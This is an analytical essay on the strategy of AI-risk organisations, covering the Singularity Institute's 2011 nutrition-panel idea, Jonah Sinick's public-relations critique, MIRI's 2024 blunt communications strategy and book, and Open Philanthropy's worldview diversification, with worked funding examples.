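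Mowshowitz's explanation is that patients want to feel they have done the responsible thing more than they want to get well. Given his evidence, it could also be that ordinary medicine heals people reasonably well and MetaMed added too little to justify its price. He believed its research was good, but admitted that he was biased and that "we will never know for sure".

### Proof of skill

Karnofsky and the Institute disagreed about a lot in 2011, but they shared an assumption that makes the nutrition panel a reasonable idea. Both thought that some people are unusually good at thinking in general, and that the skill carries over from one subject to another. The Institute's strategic plan lists rationality among its values and calls it a toolkit for hard problems, including those of advanced AI. If the assumption is true, success in nutrition is evidence of skill at AI safety. How strong the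 evidence is depends on how much more often skilled teams succeed than unskilled ones:

odds after a success = odds before × (chance that a skilled team succeeds ÷ chance that an unskilled team succeeds)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a team can do useful safety work. She thinks such a team would write a good review of nutrition 60 per cent of the time, and any other team 20 per cent. A good review should raise her estimate from 10 to 25 per cent. A bad one should lower it to about 5 per cent, so writing a review is a real risk for the team.

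All this assumes that she can recognise a good review. If her verdict is right only 60 per cent of the time, a review that she likes should raise her estimate to less than 12 per cent. In the LessWrong discussion of the interview, one commenter asked how people would be able to tell that the panel had done its job well. He thought that there was already a lot of very impressive rationality in fields where it quickly becomes clear who was right, so newcomers would struggle to stand out, and that in other fields they might do better than everyone else without anyone noticing. Another commenter suggested that the panel could at least set out the contrary evidence and how it might be wrong. But the honest conclusion about diet might be that no advice is well supported and that people should experiment on themselves, which is hard to do and unlikely to earn anyone a reputation.

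MetaMed's clients were in the same position as donors and had their own health at stake, but according to Mowshowitz they judged the report by its appearance. Influential outsiders might have read a nutrition review more carefully, but they would have had less reason to read it at all.

Translation software is easier to judge, since anyone who reads both languages can see whether it works. It would also have answered Karnofsky's complaint in the May call that the team lacked technical credentials. But many teams can build good translation software without knowing how to make a powerful machine safe, so success would have been weak evidence that this team knew how. It would mostly have shown that the staff could do technical work. Karnofsky was not yet sure of that, so a product might well have raised his opinion of the team a little. It should not have changed the mind of someone who already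 thought the staff were able programmers but doubted their theory.

Published work on AI safety is more direct evidence, although outsiders may also find it hard to judge. In the year after Vassar left, the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications than in all its previous years combined, counting some that did not appear until 2013. MIRI also called 2012 its most successful year of fundraising. It had reorganised its accounts, donor records and website over the same period, so the papers may not explain the fundraising success. But there is no sign in the record that the Institute needed a success in nutrition first.

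### Feedback

People can discover their own mistakes by doing useful work, even if nobody else is watching. This part of Karnofsky's case depended least on public relations. The Institute could hardly object to it in principle, since it had also listed empiricism as a value in its strategic plan and promised to test beliefs against reality. Work on AI risk offered few chances for such tests. Tallinn feared a "hard takeoff", a jump to superhuman intelligence too fast for people to react, and told Karnofsky that such a change could not be corrected or reversed. An organisation that expects only one chance to get this right has good reason to practise on other problems.

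What a group learns from work on present problems depends on the feedback it gets. Developers of a translation program can get thousands of mistakes to study in an afternoon. Feedback in nutrition is slow because the effects of a diet on health can take decades to appear, and a panel that misread the evidence might disband long before anyone discovered the error. A group might still pick up general habits from either kind of work, such as noticing when it is overconfident, but even a perfect record in nutrition would not show that its theory of self-improving machines was correct.

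Organisations can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. MetaMed got plenty of it from paying customers, and its staff learned how to make reports look better. Mowshowitz thought his colleagues cared too much about patients to stop doing the real research, but he expected that enough rounds of this selection would leave only the appearance of research. A charity that took up nutrition to impress donors would face similar pressure, because it would hear from donors long before it learned whether anyone's arteries were healthier.

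This part of the case was stronger in 2011 than it is now, because researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on. They can predict how a model will behave under some method of training and find out within days whether they were right. Such experiments do not show for certain how a much more capable system would behave, but they are far more relevant to that question than a review of diets, and a safety group can run them while still working on AI safety.

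### Income

Profits can help an AI-risk organisation even if earning them shows no skill at safety work. A translation company run by people with no talent for AI safety could still pay the salaries of people who have it. Its value as a source of income depends only on whether it brings in more for safety work than it uses in staff time and donations.

The Institute did have one success of this kind, the Summit conference. Under Vassar it grew valuable enough that Singularity University, an educational company, approached the Institute in late 2011 about buying it. The sale closed in December 2012, and most of the proceeds went into a special fund for researchers on Friendly AI. The Summit was a sideline, but its talks were about AI and related technologies, so it had spread the Institute's message and attracted supporters for years before the sale.

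MetaMed, by contrast, began with $500,000 from Thiel, who was also a major funder of the Institute, and it took up some of Tallinn's time. Its staff included young people who had learned to argue on LessWrong. Without MetaMed, Thiel might not have given that money to AI research, and some of the staff might have done nothing about AI. Still, a health venture that starts within an AI-risk group's circle will tend to draw on the same few backers and recruits, at least until it makes a profit.

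### Health and education programmes at AI companies

Companies that build AI and also do safety research now pay for humanitarian work on a scale that Vassar's panel never approached. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit foundation that controls it would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its term for protection against the risks of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic signed a three-year agreement with the government of Rwanda to use its AI model, Claude, in health and education. Both companies presented these plans as ways to spread the benefits of AI. The announcements described future work, so they could not show any effect on safety research.

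The reasons Karnofsky gave in 2011 apply only partly to these companies. Neither needs to run a health programme to show that it can build AI. Both already sell products, and giving away money or software costs them something unless it wins customers later. The most likely benefit is feedback. A nurse who catches an AI model recommending the wrong dose has found a fault in the kind of system that safety researchers study, but she would be just as likely to find it if her clinic were a paying customer.

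## The case for the same aim, presented more credibly

In August 2010, Jonah Sinick published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* under his LessWrong username, multifoliaterose. He wanted the Singularity Institute to make changes such as leaving out boastful remarks. This would take no staff time, whereas a nutrition panel would have taken up a good part of it. He did not ask the Institute to take up near-term work on health, poverty or the harms of existing AI.

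### How an advocate can harm his own cause

Sinick borrowed from Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, the idea that people keep a rough mental score for everything they come across. Someone allergic to cats marks cats down, and someone who enjoys a joke by Richard Dawkins marks atheism up. If a listener hears a speaker make a claim she finds incredible, she marks him down, and if she knows that he campaigns against existential risk, she marks that down too. The effect can spread to people who have never heard him, because they avoid a subject that might associate them with such claims. If enough people react like this, fewer of them will work on the risk than if he had kept quiet, and his warnings will have made a catastrophe more likely even if everything he said was true.

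Sinick thought listeners reacted worst to claims that looked like a bid for status. His example was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a colleague would have the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up. This may have been an accurate account of the Institute's plans, but listeners had no way to check whether Yudkowsky mattered that much, and Sinick thought many would conclude that he was vain.

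At the time, Sinick believed that donating to the Institute did more harm than good. On the GiveWell blog that month, he accepted Crowley's point that donors only have to expect the risk to fall on average, but said that in practice they must take special care to check that an organisation is helping. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, agreed that it had somewhat damaged the reputation of existential risk as a subject, but thought its overall effect on that reputation was positive. Sinick replied that even if Shulman was right, donors should still withhold their money and tell the Institute that they would give it if and only if the staff became much more careful about incredible claims.

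Whether that advice is sound depends on how the Institute would respond. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good if the donor gives it now, and two units if the staff change their ways first. If she would keep the dollar unless they changed, withholding it is better only when it has more than an even chance of changing them. A small donor acting alone would rarely have such a chance, though someone who funded a large share of the budget might. She could limit the harm from a failed threat by planning to give the dollar eventually even if nothing changed, but the staff would then have little reason to take her seriously. Karnofsky also recommended withholding money in his 2012 review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in view of the Institute's finances at the time.

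Sinick's evidence was the reaction of clever people he had met in graduate school. Comments on his post added cases on both sides. One new reader said that he ought to have been exceptionally easy to win over, since he liked contrarian ideas and did not care much about academic respectability, yet he kept noticing things that would make the community look like cranks. A recent row had alarmed him in particular, in which Yudkowsky deleted a post by a user called Roko, who then left the site. Another commenter doubted that anybody outside LessWrong would ever hear about it. (They did, and the episode is now widely known as Roko's basilisk.)

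On the other side, one reader said he had become interested in AI risk only because Yudkowsky's essays on rationality had impressed him enough that he would listen to the stranger claims. Sinick replied that he was talking about the average effect, but nobody had counted how many people Yudkowsky attracted or repelled. One commenter said the video with the meteorite remark had only about 500 views. Sinick said he had chosen it as a clear example and that milder remarks had reached more people. His mechanism is plausible, but a video with 500 views cannot have done much to raise the risk of extinction.

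### Which listeners matter

Sinick had also written to Vassar. As Sinick understood the reply, Vassar thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth having. Sinick warned that he might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to clarify his position publicly.

A commenter under the post made a milder version of the same case. He was apparently Yudkowsky, since Sinick replied that his strange remarks alienated even very good people. The commenter preferred "a few really good rationalists as allies" to a lot of mediocre ones who would say "oh, cool" and do nothing. He was concerned with the top 5 per cent of people, but he still cared how fast the ideas spread, because that determined how large a population the 5 per cent came from.

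This reply works only if the remarks mostly repel the other 95 per cent. Suppose a talk reaches 1,000 people, including 50 of the kind Yudkowsky wanted, and one remark puts off 400. If all 400 come from the other 950, he loses none of the people he wanted. If ability makes no difference to how people react, he loses 20 of the 50. Sinick thought Yudkowsky was losing people who could be useful. Most of the people Sinick knew of his own ability were much less open to strange ideas than he was, and he did not think that dismissing Yudkowsky too quickly made someone useless as a researcher.

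He also pointed out that politicians' opinions matter, and that hardly any members of Congress would count as good rationalists by Yudkowsky's standard. Someone answered that he expected to have little effect on Congress, which had called prediction markets, where people bet on future events, "terror markets". But another commenter listed several groups whose awareness could matter a great deal, including government funding agencies, technology companies and bright young people choosing careers. An organisation that needs any of these groups cannot set its tone only for the top 5 per cent.

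### Whether softer claims are honest

Several readers objected to Sinick's advice because it seemed to ask for insincerity. One of them used to get nervous when he watched Yudkowsky debate online, expecting him to back away from some belief that sounded mad. Instead Yudkowsky answered directly and came across as reasonable. The commenter said he would have stopped listening to a speaker who gave a more acceptable argument without believing it, and he thought most people can spot this sort of hypocrisy. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, objected on principle that a person is as confident as he happens to be, and that changing how confident he appears is "equivalent to lying".

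Someone else asked Sinick what Yudkowsky should say if a donor asked whether he thought the Institute's work was worth more than what everybody else was doing. The Institute was asking people for money, so the question would come up sooner or later. Sinick replied that organisations normally keep some information back until somebody asks. He also thought that Yudkowsky could ask for money without making the comparison. Sinick himself believed that existential risk was the cause that could make the best use of more funding, even though he thought certain politicians did more for humanity than all existential-risk researchers put together.

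He answered Nesov more fully that October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (2010). A speaker can give his reasons before his conclusion. He will seem less certain, at least at first, but he has said nothing false, and the listener has a better chance to judge the reasons for herself.

Sinick has the stronger argument, because Nesov's principle rules out feigning doubt but doesn't require anyone to open with their most startling belief. Listeners also don't always interpret confidence as a probability. A programmer in the same discussion said his colleagues complained that he used "maybe" and "probably" too much, even though "it'll probably work" described well how often his programs worked.

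Another commenter suggested that people disliked Yudkowsky's remarks because they didn't share his moral assumption, and that overconfidence had little to do with it. The claim that the Institute's work was worth more than almost anyone else's depends on counting future lives as Bostrom does, and most people don't. It sounded to them as if he had chosen a standard they had never accepted, on which he happened to do well, and was ranking their life's work by it. The commenter compared their anger to the anger vegetarians provoke. Sinick agreed completely. If this is right, Yudkowsky could have avoided some of the offence by stating his moral assumption openly, which would also have been more candid.

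### Sinick's own public relations

By October 2010, Sinick thought his criticisms had failed because of poor public relations. He had published four posts, and in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* he listed eight mistakes. He had started during the Singularity Summit, when the staff were too busy to reply, and some readers took this for an ambush. He had not balanced his criticism with praise for what he thought the Institute did well. He had kept posting while upset, and had made personal criticisms before trying anything gentler.

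One of the mistakes concerned general humanitarian work. Sinick had written that VillageReach and Stop TB, two health charities recommended by GiveWell, were better choices than the Institute even for donors who accepted Bostrom's argument. Readers knew he had given only to VillageReach and concluded that he was campaigning for aid to poor countries and against work on existential risk. Shulman called the comparison "baffling". Another reader asked why Sinick had not recommended the Future of Humanity Institute if he wanted a respectable account of existential risk.

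Sinick's reason was that he believed gifts to GiveWell's charities strengthened a culture of effective giving, which would meaningfully reduce existential risk in the long run. He had not explained this in the post, and he admitted that nobody could have guessed it. He also realised that most of the Institute's donors were not considering health charities, so the comparison had damaged his credibility without affecting anyone's decision.

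He had also been wrong about some facts. After the posts came out, he talked to Shulman at length and learned that the Institute was doing valuable things he had not known about, and that he had misread some of its policies. He wished he had shown Shulman the drafts.

In 2014 he noted that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI, but he did not dispute the mechanism he had described, and his own experience is a fair example of it. Some readers disliked his timing and tone and stopped taking his arguments seriously, as he had said people did with Yudkowsky. But this is his own explanation of why others disagreed with him, and some of them may just have thought he was wrong.

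### Three kinds of mainstreaming

Advising an organisation to become more mainstream can mean asking it to leave out side claims, to seek academic publication and affiliation, or to give a different reason for its work. Sinick mainly wanted the Institute to leave out side claims, and people around it were known for their views on many subjects besides AI. One commenter dreaded being confronted with Yudkowsky's remark that parents who do not sign their children up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) are lousy parents. The argument about AI does not depend on cryonics, so an advocate can stop mentioning cryonics without misleading anyone about AI, as long as he answers truthfully when asked.

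Presenting the same aim more credibly has almost no downside, but the gain is limited too. One of the Institute's defenders argued that most people would have called the idea of Friendly AI crazy fifteen years earlier, whoever had proposed it, and that good manners could not have changed that. Even so, the Institute had no reason to give people extra grounds for dismissing it. One commenter was embarrassed to mention the Institute's full name because he associated the word "singularity" with cranks.

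Academic publication takes a lot more time. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, a commenter noted that the Institute's list of achievements included no peer-reviewed journal articles after ten years. He had just read nearly everything published on machine ethics, and estimated that the field had not caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. He thought the Institute had got so far ahead partly because it did not spend time reading mostly useless papers and writing more in the same style. But without such papers, people kept asking why nobody could just tell a machine to maximise human happiness, and the answer was scattered over hundreds of pages of unfamiliar terms. He was writing a guide himself and thought the effort was worthwhile, though probably not for Yudkowsky, who he thought should continue his research.

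His estimate of the Institute's lead is a supporter's, and outsiders could hardly check it without the papers he wanted. Publishing is more honest than keeping quiet about cryonics, because an author has to expose his claims to referees who may reject them. It can therefore improve the work as well as its reputation. How much research is given up depends on who writes the papers, as in the example of the two groups and comparative advantage. A good expositor gives up less than Yudkowsky would have.

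Changing the stated reason for the work is harder to defend. In 2010 one LessWrong reader proposed replacing the Institute with one that studied the dangers of AI in general. It would assess each type of system for the harm it might do, such as taking people's jobs, letting hackers in, or improving itself out of control. He thought scientists would be more likely to trust the new institute on Friendly AI if it did a good job on robots. Somebody answered that safe robots "have nothing whatsoever to do with" Friendly AI, and that saying otherwise would be incompetent or a lie. A researcher whose dissertation was about moral robots agreed that the two subjects were pretty much unrelated.

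The proposal would have been honest if the new institute had really studied robots and thought the work was useful. That research would then have been near-term work on AI harms, and would have taken staff time just as a nutrition panel would. An institute that talked about jobs while its staff worked only on extinction risk would be deceiving its supporters, and could lose them when they found out.

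Even if they never found out, it might get the wrong kind of help. A legislator worried about jobs may vote for retraining, which does nothing to stop a machine from killing people. The problem is smaller when one measure deals with both dangers. An advocate sincerely worried about both can then lead with whichever her audience cares about.

### MIRI chooses to be blunt

MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, concentrated on technical research until about 2022, when it began to change course. In its 2024 mission update, it expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research. Only two people worked on communications at the start of that year, according to the team's annual recap. One was the new manager, Gretta Duleba, who set out the plan in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced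 AI systems worldwide.

People had told Duleba that MIRI should be more diplomatic and protect its credibility by not being weird. She rejected this advice for three reasons. Many other organisations were already compromising and building coalitions, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public, which left room for someone candid. Audiences were also tired of ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Probably most important, MIRI wanted such drastic measures that "nothing but the full unvarnished message" would lead anyone to adopt them.

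The first reason could be sound even if it would be a mistake for every organisation to be blunt, since it only requires that someone fill the gap. But Sinick had argued that one speaker who isn't credible lowers the standing of everyone who works on the same risk. If so, MIRI's bluntness could make things harder for the diplomatic organisations as well as for MIRI. It could also help those organisations by making their requests look moderate. Duleba did not say which effect she expected.

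Her last reason is the strongest, because it follows from MIRI's goal of stopping the AI industry. A legislator who thinks AI is a moderate risk will not vote for that, however much he trusts the person who warned him. An organisation that only wants research funding has less need to convince people that they are about to die.

The style was as blunt as it had been in 2010, but the reason for it was nearly the opposite. According to Sinick, Vassar didn't mind driving people away because he thought they weren't worth having. Duleba wanted to reach policymakers, their advisers and the general public, and thought plain speaking was the way to do it. She still cared about technical readers, partly because only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

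MIRI accepted some of its critics' points. Duleba acknowledged that people might discount what MIRI said or stop inviting it in the short term. She had no plans to make Yudkowsky more famous, partly because the team already had too little of his time and energy. She also hoped to find another spokesperson.

An organisation can also change its tone without changing its claim. In *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Peter Barnett, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, said he enjoyed Yudkowsky's other writing but understood why some people found it arrogant. He thought the new book, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was more measured.

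The book's title is not measured, and it states the conclusion before the reasons, the order Sinick had advised against. In other ways the book is close to what he wanted. Its startling claim is about machines rather than the authors' own importance, and the whole book argues for it. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), Soares wrote that many people were alarmed about AI but afraid of sounding alarmist, and that he hoped the book would make it easier for them to speak up. If he is right, Sinick's mechanism can also work in reverse, with one prominent speaker making a subject safer for others to discuss.

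Scott Alexander, whose picture of the mind Sinick had borrowed, reviewed the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025). He thought that both MIRI and the more cautious groups believed what they said and did not want to adjust it for publicity. Each side also thought that the message it already believed was the better publicity, which is a good reason to distrust both sides' judgement about what persuades people.

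### What the book achieved

The book came out on 16 September 2025, and MIRI offered help to reading groups, possibly including free copies. In its year-end fundraising appeal, MIRI reported that the book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Its endorsers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg and the economist Ben Bernanke to Steve Bannon, and interviews with its authors had received millions of views. Reviews were polarised. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than any income it brought in, though MIRI had never expected to make money.

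None of this shows that bluntness persuades people better than caution does. A bestseller list measures a single week's sales, and Soares had asked supporters to order early because those orders count towards the first week, so the ranking partly reflects how many supporters MIRI already had. The endorsements are better evidence against the fear that extreme claims drive respectable people away, since the endorsers included a retired three-star general and several former White House security officials.

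MIRI also reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive, and that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. One participant in the 2010 discussion had expected to have little effect on Congress. But MIRI's reports are its own accounts of private conversations, made in a fundraising appeal, and it had other reasons to expect a better hearing in 2025, since AI was constantly in the news. In the same appeal, MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and left open whether the politicians would act.

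The book's critics objected more to its arguments than to its tone. Clara Collier wrote in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* (2025) that the first two thirds told roughly the same story that Yudkowsky's circle had told on blogs and mailing lists between 2005 and 2008. Since then, many more people had taken up AI safety, and plenty of them did not share MIRI's outlook. A better tone would not satisfy Collier, nor would it satisfy a commenter on the 2024 strategy who praised MIRI for its honesty but questioned Yudkowsky's record of predicting how AI would develop.

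Donors also had doubts about MIRI's transparency and results. Sinick had asked for more transparency in 2010. In a comment on the appeal, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's projects and budgets, which projects had succeeded, and how the staff could tell. An employee, speaking for himself, replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk" and that an ambitious research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He added that MIRI was looking for donors who would pay for unusual experiments without a full justification of each. The appeal did say that the communications team hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked.

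## Dividing causes among funders and within a movement

An organisation can concentrate on one thing if others do the rest. Duleba applied this reasoning to tone when she decided that MIRI could be blunt while other groups were diplomatic. Large funders apply it to causes by paying one charity to distribute bed nets against malaria and another to study AI. The near-term work they fund is mostly general humanitarian aid, such as health care in poor countries, and seldom concerns the harms of existing AI.

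The best-known funder of this kind is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It began inside GiveWell, after Karnofsky and his colleagues met Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who wanted to give away their fortune. GiveWell made recommendations to the public and insisted on strong evidence. Karnofsky told the journalist Ezra Klein, in The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021), that advising one very rich family made it possible to fund projects that would often disappoint, as long as an occasional huge success made up for the rest.

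### Why back more than one cause

Karnofsky explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Someone who counts future lives fully may conclude that preventing extinction matters most, while someone who distrusts calculations about the far future may prefer bed nets. They can disagree about facts, morality and how to act when unsure, and often they can't tell which. Open Philanthropy found several worldviews plausible and decided to put substantial money behind each.

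He admitted that there was a good case for backing only the best guess. If a donation would be 10,000 times as valuable under one worldview as under the others, that worldview is the best bet even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Investors spread their money to avoid ruin, but a funder that accomplishes nothing suffers no penalty comparable to bankruptcy.

Karnofsky answered that returns diminish. He thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best work on AI risk, help the field grow and attract other donors. Beyond that, he guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a fixed sum does five units of good in the best of ten causes and one unit in each of the other nine. A funder with ten such sums gets 14 units by giving one to each cause, but only 10 by giving them all to the best cause, since ten times the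 money there does only twice the good.

In a footnote he supposed that the estimates were also badly wrong. One of the ten causes, and nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units, and another is worth nothing. A funder who spreads her money is certain to reach the valuable cause and gets about 1,011 units on average. If she backs only her favourite, it has a one in ten chance of being the valuable one, and she gets about 208 units on average. Spreading does better only because of diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, backing the favourite would yield 1,040 units on average, slightly more than spreading. So uncertainty alone is no reason to diversify for a funder who cares only about the average result.

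For the same reason, small donors should not copy large ones. Karnofsky did not recommend the policy to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. Such a person can give everything to the best cause without coming close to running out of good projects to fund.

### A worked allocation

Suppose a funder has $110 million a year to divide between AI risk and global health, and that the good each cause does is

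*v* × *m*^0.3

where *m* is the money it receives and *v* is how valuable the cause is. An exponent of 0.3 matches Karnofsky's guess, since ten times the money then does about twice the good. The best division depends on how much more valuable AI work is when both causes receive equal amounts.

| Good done by AI work, compared with health work on the same budget | To AI risk | To health |
|---|---|---|
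| The same | $55 million | $55 million |
| 5 times as much | $100 million | $10 million |
| 100 times as much | nearly all | about $150,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | nearly all | about $6,000 |

In the second row, AI work receives ten times as much money and does ten times as much good, so the next dollar would do equal good in either cause. The formula always gives health some money because it makes the first dollar in any cause extraordinarily productive. This isn't true of real causes, so in the last two rows a sensible funder would probably give everything to AI.

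This table also contains the main objection to worldview diversification. A funder who trusts expected value needs no special policy. She gives each dollar to whichever cause has the highest marginal value, and if returns diminish quickly enough, she will end up supporting several causes anyway. If one cause still has the highest marginal value after receiving all her money, supporting the others is a waste.

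Karnofsky conceded much of this, writing that his argument from expected value holds only if the worldviews are reasonably close, and that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Bostrom's estimates of future lives imply a far larger gap between AI risk and health. Karnofsky thought that the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark" once he allowed for doubts about expected value itself, but he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model. People who share those doubts can accept the policy, but someone who trusts the expected-value calculation will think Karnofsky has assumed what he needed to prove.

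Diminishing returns also vary by cause. Karnofsky, for example, saw little sign of them in giving cash to poor people. A funder could therefore pay for AI projects until the next one would do less good than cash, then give the rest of her money as cash. If she were rich enough, most of her money would go to the poor, even if she thought the first few AI projects were far more valuable. At the time, Open Philanthropy roughly compared possible grants with cash transfers.

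### When the values have no common unit

By January 2018 Open Philanthropy had a more basic reason to distrust a single calculation, which was that the result can depend on the unit used. In its example, one view gives a chicken at least 1 per cent of the moral weight of a human, and another gives it none. Someone who thinks the first view has a 10 per cent chance of being right might average the two and give a chicken 0.1 per cent of a human's weight, which is enough to direct a great deal of money to chickens. But if she takes the chicken as her unit, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is then astronomical too, and the money goes to humans. The probabilities are the same in both calculations and don't determine which unit to use.

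Future people raise the same difficulty. If value is measured in present lives, even a modest chance that future lives count equally makes the future dominate, because there could be so many of them. If value is measured in future lives, a modest chance that only present people matter makes each present life worth an unlimited number of future ones. Open Philanthropy found the first kind of calculation more intuitive for chickens, but saw no clear principle for choosing it.

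Karnofsky suggested thinking of worldviews as people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will put some of it into each person's favourite cause. Suppose ten people are each equally likely to end up with all the money, and that giving a cause ten times as much money does twice as much good. Without an agreement, each cause has a one in ten chance of getting two units of good, an average of 0.2. An agreement to share equally gives every cause one unit for certain, so even someone who cares only about preventing extinction should sign it.

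She has less reason to keep the agreement once she is rich, since sharing halves what she does for her own cause. The agreement is also hypothetical. The thought experiment may describe a fair way to treat people who disagree, but a funder who thinks humanity's survival is at stake may not consider fairness among donors very important.

A more modest principle is that funders should sometimes take exceptional opportunities outside the cause they favour. In another example from 2018, Open Philanthropy imagined a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million years of human life for $1 million. This was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best human charities usually are, but still less than half as cost-effective as helping hens if a year of a hen's life counts for 0.5 per cent of a human year. Open Philanthropy thought that a funder unsure whether hens count for that much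 should pay for the treatment, because it would do an extraordinary amount of good if they don't and lose only an ordinary amount if they do. By the same reasoning, a funder that favours AI should sometimes pay for a remarkable health project, but not for a merely good one.

### Knowing several fields

Supporting several causes also makes it easier to change direction. Karnofsky had done so himself, and AI is the first of the three issues in his *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). A funder that already has staff and knowledge in a field can increase its spending quickly if the cause starts to look more important, whereas one starting from nothing may lose years.

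He listed several other advantages. Staff working on causes such as criminal justice reform could expect to see results and learn from them, while work on global catastrophes gave them little feedback. People sometimes questioned Open Philanthropy's motives for supporting unusual causes, and might understand those motives better if they also saw it supporting familiar ones. Open Philanthropy could also hope to check its own judgement, because a funder that backs ten independent long shots, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. With only one such bet, the funder will probably see it fail and never learn whether it was sensible.

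Near-term work can have spillovers, such as the credibility that the Singularity Institute's staff hoped to gain from their nutrition panel in 2011. A large funder can pursue these more easily. Karnofsky thought that a cause needed one full-time employee, with help from one to three others who knew enough to comment. The Institute could hardly spare one of its four employees, whereas Open Philanthropy could hire another person.

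In its 2018 plans, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected to recommend that at least half go to work on the long-term future, which includes preventing pandemics as well as AI risk. About 10 per cent would go to what it called straightforward charity, probably GiveWell's recommendations. It also expected to spend at least $50 million a year each on scientific research and on causes that involve government policy. The funders would make the final decision, and Open Philanthropy warned that these forecasts could easily change.

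A funder could also save the money. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* describes an earlier plan to consider whether to expand near-term programmes or keep the money for later work on the long-term future. The case for saving depends on whether better projects will appear and on how long the funder has. A funder that expects dangerous AI within a few years has little reason to wait.

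### The case against unproven causes

Diversification gives AI risk a share of the money even if nobody can show that the work succeeds. Peter Wildeford (2013), then named Peter Hurford, argued in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* that donors should give most of their money to other causes. He agreed with Bostrom that the far future mattered most and that people could influence it, but he did not think they could do so reliably. He planned to resume giving to GiveWell's top charities unless a donation elsewhere would teach him something.

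Wildeford's evidence was that plausible projects often disappoint. An American programme that taught parents and children to read together had no effect on literacy. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach, the charity Sinick gave to, saved a life for less than $1,000, but after further investigation it was no longer sure the charity had any impact. One published estimate said that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 for each year of healthy life. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet, and the corrected figure was $326.43. Since an estimate for a treatment already in use could be wrong by a factor of about 100, Wildeford saw no reason to trust estimates about machines that did not yet exist.

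An error of that size would not by itself defeat the argument from stakes. On Bostrom's figures, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation, and a hundredth of that is still a million. Wildeford also cited the financial crisis, when one assumption about whether mortgages would default together could change an estimate of risk 160,000-fold. Even an error that large would leave 625 lives saved in expectation. His argument has to be that donors can't tell whether a project reduces the risk, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

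He compared the choice to a lottery ticket that costs $2 and might win $100, at odds the seller doesn't reveal. He would be reluctant to buy it even if he knew the chance was between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. Yet if every chance in that range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 19 and the ticket is worth more than $5. One commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* thought the reluctance came from distrust of the seller, who sets the rules and profits when players lose. Nobody sets the odds of an AI catastrophe to profit from donors, but some of the suspicion is still reasonable because a charity chooses which arguments to show them.

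Another commenter made the more damaging reply that bed nets were also an unproven cause by Wildeford's own standard. He said that the far future mattered most, but the bed-net trials measured whether people got malaria, not whether humanity would survive. The commenter thought that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had made a better case for their effect on the far future than the bed-net charity had. Wildeford can still say that the nets certainly help people now and may also help the future. Whether that is enough depends on how much weight he gives to the present, which is again a matter of moral outlook.

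MIRI's side later answered Wildeford by comparing its work to nuclear safety in 1942. Physicists were then trying to build an atomic bomb, and nobody, it argued, would have called work on making nuclear energy safe speculative. It said that Wildeford's examples were mostly of social programmes, whereas people have a good record of creating mathematical theories, such as those of probability and computing. It also argued that donors should fund several teams if any one was unlikely to succeed, and that the work provided feedback because mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct. But a correct theorem may still do nothing to make a machine safe. The MIRI employee who said that its ambitious research effort of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing did not blame faulty proofs.

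Wildeford later regretted writing so much about what was "unproven". He had meant to favour work that gets quick feedback and proceeds by experiment, not to insist on a randomised trial for everything. He also agreed that people learn more about a speculative cause by working on it than by giving it money. AI safety comes closer to his standard now that researchers can experiment on capable systems. He went on to run the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on one of the causes he had told donors to avoid.

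### Whether causes have to compete

In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), Yudkowsky doubted that each dollar people give to one cause is a dollar less for another. He argued that fighting over which cause is best may reduce the total amount that people give. Most people wish they did more good than they manage to, and willpower limits them more than money does. They also keep separate mental accounts and like to spread their gifts in case one fails, so telling them about another cause may persuade them to give more altogether.

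Yudkowsky reported a remark by the incoming president of an organisation, probably Vassar, that it had had little success telling people its work was the best thing they could do. The X Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for inventions, did much better by telling rich people "Here is a cool thing you can do." Yudkowsky thought the stronger claim added little motivation, was far harder to prove, and prompted donors to compare the project with everything else they valued, including gifts they had already made and felt good about.

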